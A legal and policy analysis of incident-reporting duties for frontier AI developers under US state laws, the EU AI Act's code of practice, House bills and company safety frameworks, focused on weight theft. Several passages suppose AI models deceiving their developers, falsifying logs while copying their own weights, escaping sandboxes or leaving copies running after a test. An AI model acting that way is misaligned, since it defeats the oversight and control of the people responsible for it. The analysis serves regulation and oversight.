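California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories:

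- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer, under certain conditions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

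The condition about death or injury applies to access, modification and exfiltration alike. Kodama and Chen (2026) read the category the same way in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI developers' staff. In the hypothetical intrusion, neither Thursday's blocked transfer nor Saturday's completed theft would be a critical safety incident, so the developer would not have to report either one to California, even if it knew who had the copy.

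One person's minor injury is enough to meet the condition, but the developer has to connect that injury to the stolen weights. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy, and if the thief uses it to attack a hospital and a patient is injured, investigators may never learn which model the thief used. The developer could then be obliged to report an incident it had no way of discovering.

Financial harm below the catastrophic level doesn't count. A thief who used the stolen model to take $900 million from banks without injuring anyone would stay under the $1 billion threshold. The law's definition of property includes intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that stealing weights worth more than $1 billion meets the threshold, but this argument is weak when the developer still has the original file. A fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count either, according to an Assembly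 committee's analysis of the bill.

Every frontier developer must report. However, the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which Kodama and Chen quote, applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

### When a model deceives its developer

The deception category is the only one that requires no completed harm, but an event must meet several conditions. One is that the model used "deceptive techniques", which SB 53 doesn't define. A model that deleted log entries to hide its activity would probably meet this condition, but one that openly used a permission left on by mistake might not. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, notes that deception is especially hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions.

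The model must direct the deception at its own developer to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer doesn't count, and neither does a thief using another company's model to trick the developer's staff into giving up a password.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers deliberately give models opportunities to deceive in tests, and without this exclusion they might have to report every test in which a model did so. Arnold and Llerena argue, however, that a test of hacking ability isn't designed to elicit deception, so unexpected deception during such a test could still be reportable.

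Finally, the model must deceive "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. They also object that a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether an event was deceptive or revealed greater risk, even though reports are meant to produce that information. The objection is persuasive for a first notice, which could be short and tentative, but less so for a detailed report, which would be of little use before the developer had investigated.

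The words "to subvert" describe the model's aim, so the category can cover failed attempts. For example, a model might falsify its activity logs while trying to copy its own weights to an outside server, and a control on outgoing traffic might stop the transfer. The developer must report the episode if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even though no weights left. If a human intruder copies the whole file, however, the developer does not have to report it until somebody is hurt. One justification for the difference is that a deceptive model remains in the developer's systems and may try again, although the danger from a theft also continues because the thief keeps the copy.

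### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's definition almost word for word. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both apply the condition about death or bodily injury to weight theft. The two laws differ from California's mainly in how soon a developer must report and how sure it must be before reporting.

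| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | When it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
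| Start of reporting duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |

The reporting section of the Illinois act does not set its own start date. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists 1 January 2027. The act applies the year 2028 to developers' safety frameworks and audits, not to incident reports, though the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could suggest that reporting starts that year.

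New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when a developer makes a determination "or" learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A developer might argue that it can use the later date and wait for its formal determination. New York could reply that this would make the reasonable-belief test pointless. Illinois avoids the dispute by using only that test.

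The New York and Illinois laws refer to facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", whereas CIRCIA's test is what the company reasonably believes. Under the two state laws, the reporting period may therefore begin when an analyst sees strong evidence, even if the analyst draws the wrong conclusion from it. One strange login would not be enough, because the developer would need grounds to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred, which for stolen weights includes an injury resulting from the theft. The lower standard of proof lets a developer report a suspected injury, but a suspected theft alone is still not reportable.

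All three states also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft becomes one only after it has injured somebody, so the rule doesn't cover a theft by a group that is planning an attack but has not yet injured anyone. It can apply when a stolen model that has injured one person threatens others, or when a deceptive model poses a danger before anyone is hurt.

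A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the developer can amend the report later. All three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws and require only anonymised summaries for officials and legislators. California's summaries begin in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because the reports are short and confidential, it is harder to argue that reporting a harmless theft would greatly burden the developer.

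New York's new office might be able to require notice of weight theft before any injury occurs. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" by regulation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). A developer could object that the legislature had already decided which thefts must be reported. A separate requirement would be easier to defend than a new definition of a critical safety incident.

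States may learn about a harmless theft in other ways, but none is as quick or reliable as a duty to report it. Large frontier developers must publish and follow frameworks that describe how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer whose framework promises to notify the state of any weight theft could face a penalty for failing to do so. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which might uncover an earlier theft. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about developer activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

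Some bills in Congress would displace these state duties. The state laws also let officials accept compliance with a sufficiently similar federal rule instead, but that rule must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify, because its purpose is much broader.

### How the harm condition spread

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to report stolen weights. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a draft dated 8 July that covered unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration without mentioning harm. Developers would have had 15 days from discovery to tell the Attorney General. Saturday's theft would have qualified, and so would Thursday's blocked transfer if the intruder had opened the weight file before trying to send it. The draft didn't cover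 attempts as such, but unauthorised access would have been reportable even if the intruder copied nothing.

The deception category was also wider, because it included deception that didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. Loss of control could count even if it caused only financial loss or property damage.

By 5 September, amendments had added the condition about death or bodily injury to the bill. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53*, lists this change among those that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. The committee attributes the narrowing to the opposition as a whole, so it isn't clear which group, if any, objected specifically to reporting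 stolen weights.

There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July text. It covered any foundation model belonging to a large developer, including old or weak ones, and would have required a report even if a curious employee opened a weight file without permission. The September bill excluded the old and weak models by covering only frontier models, and legislators could have excluded cases like the employee's by requiring evidence of copying or hostile intent. The injury condition went much further, because it also excluded a foreign intelligence service's theft of the most capable model in the world.

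New York's original RAISE Act, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, took a different approach. It required a report of the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights if the event also provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through specified uses of the model. A theft that had not yet caused harm could therefore qualify if the thief was likely to use the model for an attack, while access by a curious employee probably would not. "Escape" would have covered self-exfiltration. Reportable events also included "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which might have covered some distillation campaigns.

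The developer had 72 hours to report such an incident to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to the reporting section in Counsel Stack. In that time it would have had to judge the thief's capabilities and intentions, and that judgment could be disputed. Even so, the rule would have allowed a report before anyone suffered harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise based largely on California's wording. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents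 that had definitely happened. Lawmakers won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard, but not their definition of an incident.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed and replaced the original article. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Counsel Stack marks the original definitions as effective from 19 March, so New York's broader rule may briefly have been law. The amendment's narrower definition came from California, where legislators had adopted it as a concession to their opponents. Illinois then adopted it too, making it the rule in three states.

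Arnold and Llerena argue that legislators should make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm has followed. They point out that governments would learn little they did not already know from a law limited to massive damage or loss of life. This is convincing for a disaster that kills 50 people, but the authorities might know about an injury caused with stolen weights without knowing which model was involved. A report of the theft would give them a reason to look for the connection.

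### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

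The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition doesn't mention model weights. "Indirectly" covers harm that follows through a longer chain of causes, but the harm must still occur. A developer could regard the theft of weights as serious harm to its own property, but a break-in to a company's network isn't obviously an incident or malfunction of an AI system.

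The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, deals with theft more directly. It expressly includes weight exfiltration among serious cybersecurity breaches. Kodama and Chen list the Code's deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

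A signatory therefore has less time to report stolen weights than to report a death. The shorter deadline makes sense if the aim is to limit further damage, because an intruder may still be inside the network and other developers may be facing the same attack.

As the Code is worded, these deadlines depend on whether the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach. This fits a model copying its own weights better than a human stealing them, because a stolen model doesn't normally cause its own theft. But the Code refers to "(self-)exfiltration", and the brackets suggest that it covers ordinary exfiltration too. A signatory that didn't report a human theft because the model hadn't caused it would be relying on a very narrow reading.

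The Code also covers cases in which the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model's involvement caused the breach. The suspicion concerns the link between the model and the breach, not whether a breach took place. The rule therefore helps when a company has found an intrusion and is trying to work out whether its model caused it. It helps less when an analyst has an alert but doesn't know whether there has been an intrusion. The five days start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so an alert that nobody investigates would probably not start them.

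The signatory might have to report Thursday's blocked transfer as a serious cybersecurity breach, even though the exfiltration wasn't completed, because an outsider had entered the network and reached the weights. That depends on what counts as "serious" and on the same question about the model's involvement. Monday's rejected passwords would not qualify as a serious breach.

The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for near misses. A report on a serious incident must eventually include any patterns from the signatory's monitoring that are connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A near miss can also be a reason to update the document in which a signatory justifies the model's risks to the AI Office. If a developer stops five attempts to steal its weights and the sixth succeeds, the AI Office might learn of the first five only from the report on the sixth.

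While an incident is unresolved, the signatory must send a further report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. It is unclear when a weight theft is resolved, because the developer can close the route the thief used but can't recover the copy. If "resolved" meant that nobody could misuse the weights any longer, the reports might never end. Under a more practical reading, they would end once the developer had removed the intruder and fixed the weakness.

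### Who has to follow the Code

Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter. Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed in 2025, but Meta declined. A non-signatory must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it has other adequate means of doing so, but it has not accepted the Code's five-day rule. Meta could therefore argue that the Act doesn't require it to report a theft that has caused no listed harm.

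Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025. The Commission can enforce the Act's duties on these providers from 2 August 2026, including through fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code, so a signatory that missed the Code's five-day deadline could dispute whether it had broken the law. But the Act requires reports without undue delay, and the Commission could use the signatory's commitment to the deadline as evidence of what that means.

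According to Kodama and Chen, the Code also requires signatories to defend their models at least against outsiders who don't work for a state and against insiders, and it counts self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself, as an insider threat. A developer that meets this commitment should have the monitoring needed to detect and report a theft.

### One theft under four rules

In the timetable used earlier, the intruder copies the weights on Saturday and the developer confirms the theft at noon the following Friday. Suppose the developer has signed the Code, sells the model in Europe, and has no evidence that anyone has used the copy.

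California does not require a report, because the theft has not resulted in death or injury. New York and Illinois would not require one either once their laws took effect, for the same reason. Their deadlines are shorter and their standard of proof is lower, but the developer still has no facts that support a reasonable belief that anyone was hurt.

The Code, on its ordinary reading, requires the developer to report the theft to the AI Office. If the developer became aware only when it confirmed the theft, the first report would be due by the following Wednesday. If it had good reason by noon on Tuesday to conclude that someone had taken the weights, the AI Office could argue that the report was due on Sunday.

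An office in Brussels could therefore learn of a theft from a company in San Francisco while California's emergency office was not told. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. American officials might eventually learn of the theft this way, but probably not quickly enough to help find the intruder.

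It is less clear whether the Act would require a report if the stolen model was unreleased, because the Act's duties on providers are tied to models on the EU market. The three state laws apply to frontier models even before release, but they would still not require a report of the theft without an injury.

Suppose that three months later somebody uses the copy to attack a hospital, and a patient is injured. The theft now meets the definition in all three states. In California, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, once their laws are in force, the developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that reasonably connect the injury to its weights. If the attack poses an imminent risk to other patients, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

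| Event | Three US state laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder reaches the weights, but a control blocks the copying | No report | Possibly, if the breach is serious |
| Intruder copies the weights, with no known use | No report | First report within five days |
| Someone uses the copy and injures one person | Report within 72 hours or 15 days, depending on the state | Theft already reportable; the injury may require another report |
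| Model falsifies logs while trying to copy itself, but fails | Report if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the breach is serious |

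## Federal AI bills and attempted weight theft

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would require developers to report stolen model weights even if the theft injured no one. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Only Moran's bill mentions attempted theft.

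### The credible-prospect test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require reporting from developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce decides could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have 180 days to set the thresholds, which could be based on a model's capabilities rather than the computing power used to train it.

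The bill's clause on weights covers three kinds of activity:

- unauthorised access to weights, theft of weights, and attempted theft "that the developer reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining";
- signs that somebody has copied the weights out or seriously compromised them;
- behaviour suggesting that a model is "autonomously attempting to exfiltrate" weights, or otherwise helping to transfer them without permission.

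The developer judges whether an attempt had a credible prospect of success. The judgement must be reasonable, and Commerce could demand the developer's records to check it. The bill doesn't list the evidence a developer should consider. Relevant facts would probably include how far the attacker got, which passwords they held, which other routes were open, and whether they could have moved a file of several terabytes. Commerce would have to issue guidelines, which could list these facts.

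It is also unclear whether the developer should consider its own defences when judging whether an attempt had a credible prospect of success. Suppose an intruder inside the network has an administrator's password for the weight server, but the server also requires a hardware key and refuses the login. The developer could argue that the key requirement made the attempt hopeless. By that reasoning, almost any theft blocked by a reliable control would have had no credible prospect, and "attempted theft" would cover very little. Ignoring the defences would make the term too broad, because even Monday's random password guesses in the hypothetical intrusion might have succeeded on an unprotected system. A more workable approach is to ask what the attacker could still have tried from the position they had reached. The intruder at the weight server might have stolen a key next, so that attempt would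 probably count.

A rule on reporting attempted theft matters mainly when the attacker does not gain access to the weights. On Thursday the intruder opened the weight file in order to send it, so the developer would have to report unauthorised access even if the transfer had no credible prospect of success.

A developer that never investigates may never make an assessment at all. Moran's bill has no equivalent of HIPAA's reasonable-diligence test.

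### What the qualifier governs

The credible-prospect wording is badly drafted. "Obtaining" has no object, so the reader has to supply "the weights". It is also unclear whether the qualifier applies only to attempted theft or to access and theft as well.

The choice would matter for an employee who opens a weight file without permission but has no means of copying it. The developer must report the incident if the qualifier applies only to attempted theft, but if it applies to the whole list, the developer could argue that the employee had no credible prospect of obtaining the weights. The narrower reading is more convincing, because there is no need to test whether a completed theft could have succeeded. Courts also often attach a qualifier to the nearest item in a list. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "any attempted theft that the developer reasonably assesses had a credible prospect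 of success".

A press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, describes this category as "unauthorized access to or theft of model weights" and leaves out attempts. A developer that read only the press release would not learn that the bill also requires reporting attempts.

The bill covers suspected theft with the words "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated", but sets no minimum strength for the evidence. In the timetable used earlier, the company notices strange traffic on Monday and confirms the theft on Friday. Commerce could argue that the traffic was already evidence, which would make the report due the following Monday. The company could reply that unusual traffic has many causes, and that this traffic became evidence of exfiltration only once somebody had examined it. Tuesday's login alert would not count under either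 argument, because it gave no information about the weights.

### Models that try to copy themselves

A developer must report a model's attempt to exfiltrate weights even if the attempt had no credible prospect of success. This covers an AI agent that tries to upload its own weights but lacks permission to read the file, whereas the developer may not have to report a human intruder who fails in the same way. One justification for the difference is that the agent's behaviour may recur wherever the model is running, including on customers' systems.

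The clause's final phrase, "outside of a testing environment", is also ambiguous. It could describe where the model behaves this way, which would exclude anything a model did in a test. Or it could describe where the weights would go, which would cover a model under test that tried to send its real weights to an outside server. The phrase may not apply to exfiltration at all, because it comes after the separate words about helping with a transfer.

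The same episode could be reportable under another part of the bill, which covers a model that attempts to evade oversight, get round safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems. That part has its own exclusion for tests, which applies only if the behaviour resulted solely from a test designed to elicit it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour is not "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment".

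The last condition could leave the exclusion with little effect. Developers run such tests largely to predict what a model will do in deployment. If testers plant a fake weight file and the model tries to copy it, the developer can rely on the exclusion only by concluding that the result doesn't predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. A developer might therefore have nothing to report under the weights clause but still have to report the model's attempt to get round its safeguards.

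### Near misses that depended on luck

Moran's bill also covers incidents that never happened if they were reasonably likely, posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and were avoided "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards, controls, or mitigations of the developer". The bill's examples of such circumstances are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of capability or intent, and "other fortuity".

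If an intruder starts copying the weight file and the developer's control on outgoing traffic cuts the connection, the developer must report the attempt under the weights clause. The attempt isn't a near miss under the bill, however, because one of the developer's own safeguards stopped it.

In the second, a thief buys a working password and hardware key for the weight server, and the police make an arrest before the thief uses either. Nobody has yet tried to steal anything from the developer's systems, so the weights clause probably doesn't apply. But if the theft was likely and the stolen model would have posed a serious risk, the developer must report a near miss once it learns of the arrest. It may have a defence based on the word "only" if one of its controls delayed the thief long enough for the police to act, because it could then argue that luck was not the sole reason the theft failed.

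The EU's NIS2 definition of a near miss includes events that a defence stopped, whereas Moran's covers only those that the developer's defences did nothing to prevent. The narrower definition makes sense for a compulsory duty, because a developer saved by luck still has the weakness that exposed it, and no successful defence has alerted it to the problem.

### Seven days, with limits on how officials use the report

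A developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Commerce could set a shorter period, and would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Without a faster deadline, a developer that blocked a transfer on Thursday could report it the following Thursday, five days after the intruder had copied the whole file by another route.

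The report must describe the incident and identify any known or suspected attacker, method of attack and failed safeguard. The developer can file with incomplete facts and supplement the report later.

A developer that fails to report could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a report ten days late could cost up to $20 million. Commerce would have to consider the developer's good faith and past violations when setting the amount.

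In return, the bill would bar anyone from using the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. It would also bar governments at every level from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, and would exempt the report from public-records laws.

There are three exceptions. Agencies could use the information to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty itself. The developer would remain liable for the underlying incident if someone proved the case with evidence obtained independently of the report. Supporting documents are protected only if they were created for the "sole purpose" of reporting, so a customer suing over a breach could probably still obtain ordinary login records.

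The first exception could conflict with the ban on regulation. If a report revealed that the server storing the model weights had no effective access control, Commerce might order the developer to install one as a preventive measure, and the developer might object that the order was regulation. The bill doesn't settle that dispute. Even so, these protections address the fear of self-incrimination more directly than the confidentiality rules in the state laws do.

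### The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to developers above the same training threshold as California's law, 10^26 operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. This wording matches California's, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, but omits the condition that the event "results in death or bodily injury". A developer would therefore have to report a theft of weights even if nobody had used the copy.

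The bill doesn't mention attempted theft, but it would still cover many failed thefts because access alone triggers the reporting requirement. A developer would have to report an intruder who opened the weight file but was blocked from transferring it, but not one who couldn't get into the weight server for lack of a hardware key.

The FRONTIER Act also has no severity threshold for access, so an employee who opens a weight file without permission and copies nothing has caused a critical safety incident. The bill defines a model weight broadly, as any numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. Moran's definition requires enough information to reproduce the model or make it usable. An intruder who copied a useless 2 per cent of the file would, read literally, have committed exfiltration under the FRONTIER Act, but unauthorised access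 or attempted theft under Moran's bill. Neither definition covers a distillation campaign.

The developer would have 72 hours to report after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, the same standard as in Illinois. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. This requirement could apply to a theft by a group preparing an attack, which the states' 24-hour rules don't cover.

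A violation of the FRONTIER Act could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue developers that failed to file them. The bill restricts access to reports within the government, but unlike Moran's bill, its reporting section doesn't ban using a report against the developer that filed it. A developer's lawyers might therefore write a much more guarded report than they would under Moran's bill, though it would arrive sooner.

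### Is every sandbox escape a loss of control?

The FRONTIER Act also makes "Loss of control" of a frontier model reportable but doesn't define the term. On the broadest reading, it covers every time a model gets out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models, and the developer must report each case.

The FRONTIER Act's text gives this reading some support. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the bill drops that condition. The bill also excludes certain tests from its category for deceptive models but not from its category for loss of control, so an escape during a test can count as a loss of control.

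The ordinary meaning of "loss of control" is narrower. Suppose an agent working on a coding test finds an open connection and downloads a software library from the internet. It has left the sandbox, but engineers can see what it is doing and end the run at any time, so they have lost containment but not control. If the agent instead starts copies of itself on an outside machine and these keep running after the engineers end the test, the developer has lost control because it can no longer stop the model, even if the copies do no damage.

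An escape that nobody notices for three days is harder to classify. The engineers could have stopped the agent at any point, but they didn't know they needed to. A regulator could fairly argue that developers don't control a model whose actions they can't see.

The bill therefore probably doesn't make every escape reportable. Developers might report most of them anyway, because wrongly deciding not to report one could cost $1 million a day. The Under Secretary could set the form of reports and ask for more information, but the bill doesn't expressly give that official power to define loss of control. Courts might have to define it unless Congress did.

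Moran's bill covers the coding test more clearly, because the agent obtained, or tried to obtain, unauthorised access to an outside system, and nobody designed the test to elicit that behaviour. The developer would have to report the behaviour even if the attempt had failed.

| Event involving a covered model | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Random password guesses, all rejected | No | No |
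| Intruder with a valid password stopped at the weight server | Yes, if the attempt had a credible prospect | No |
| Intruder opens the weight file, but a control blocks the copying | Yes | Yes |
| Employee opens the file without permission and copies nothing | Probably | Yes |
| Police arrest a thief who holds working credentials | Yes, if theft was likely and would have posed a serious risk | No |
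| Intruder copies the weights, with no known use | Yes | Yes |
| Model in ordinary use openly tries to upload its weights and fails | Yes | Probably not |
| Agent leaves a sandbox during a coding test and engineers stop it at once | Yes, if the access was unauthorised | Probably not |

### The White House framework

The Trump administration has written its own framework for overseeing the most powerful AI models before release. It includes no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Scoop*. The White House showed companies the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so attendees were largely relying on memory. A White House official told Axios that the administration was still working with industry on how to implement the framework.

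The sources described a lack of public reporting, but companies may still have agreed to report incidents to the government in confidence. Confidential reports could help an agency respond to a weight theft, but outsiders can't check what the companies promised while the text remains secret.

### A rewrite and several rivals

Neither bill has advanced far. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, and it lists no amendments. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the same committee and to the Science Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

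As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised summary on 19 November, under which more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not published the revised bill text by 29 November, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the expansion includes attempted theft.

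Moran also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Companies would have 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it would probably not cover a theft of unreleased weights. Companies would also have to preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

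House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes another House bill, under which a NIST programme would collect voluntary reports of AI vulnerabilities and failures. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

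The most recent proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November. It would require incident reporting and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the bill's text. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

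## What AI developers' policies promise to disclose

A developer can promise, in its customer contracts or its safety framework, to disclose more than the law requires. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities the developer looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such frameworks in late 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These frameworks cover preventing the theft of model weights in much more detail than reporting it.

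### Promises to prevent theft

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability it covers. A model that could substantially increase the harm from cyberattacks should have "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. A model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams should have Level 4. The framework says these measures also protect against a model exfiltrating itself.

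Google doesn't recommend more than Level 2+ security for models that are good at hacking. It argues that if someone stole one, automated cyber-defence and "social adaptation" could limit the damage, so the benefit of stronger security probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation. This argument is much stronger if the people who have to adapt know about the theft, but Google doesn't promise in its framework to tell them. A hospital that hasn't been told might notice that attacks in general were getting worse, but it couldn't prepare for the stolen model.

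OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a requirement that more than one person approve access. OpenAI also runs its models in closed environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. In the hypothetical intrusion, a restriction of this kind stopped Thursday's transfer. Anthropic similarly describes two-party controls on its models, with multifactor authentication and a separate check on each user's access.

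The other three companies make similar promises. Meta's 2025 framework calls for protection against hacking and exfiltration when a model reaches the framework's higher risk levels, as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aims for security that can stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Microsoft matches its security measures to each model's risk rating.

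All of these promises concern a company's defences. A company could keep them all, lose its weights to a more capable attacker and tell nobody, and still comply with its framework.

### Promises to report

OpenAI's framework relies on the law to set the threshold for reporting stolen weights. Staff investigate a possible incident under an internal plan, then check whether it meets "the criteria for external reporting under applicable laws and regulations". If it does, OpenAI reports it within the legal deadline. The framework therefore has the same gaps as those laws. If an intruder copied the weights and nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have to report the theft to the EU's AI Office under the code of practice, but would not have to report it to California.

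The framework also says that OpenAI will consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under its voluntary commitments. That could cover warning the government about a blocked theft, but the framework doesn't say when OpenAI would do so, and it doesn't mention attempted theft. Its description of loss of control covers a model that evades its developer's controls but doesn't mention a model that copies its own weights.

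Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is meant to satisfy California's SB 53 and other regulations. According to Anthropic's announcement, the compliance framework covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, but the announcement doesn't give a threshold for reporting a theft.

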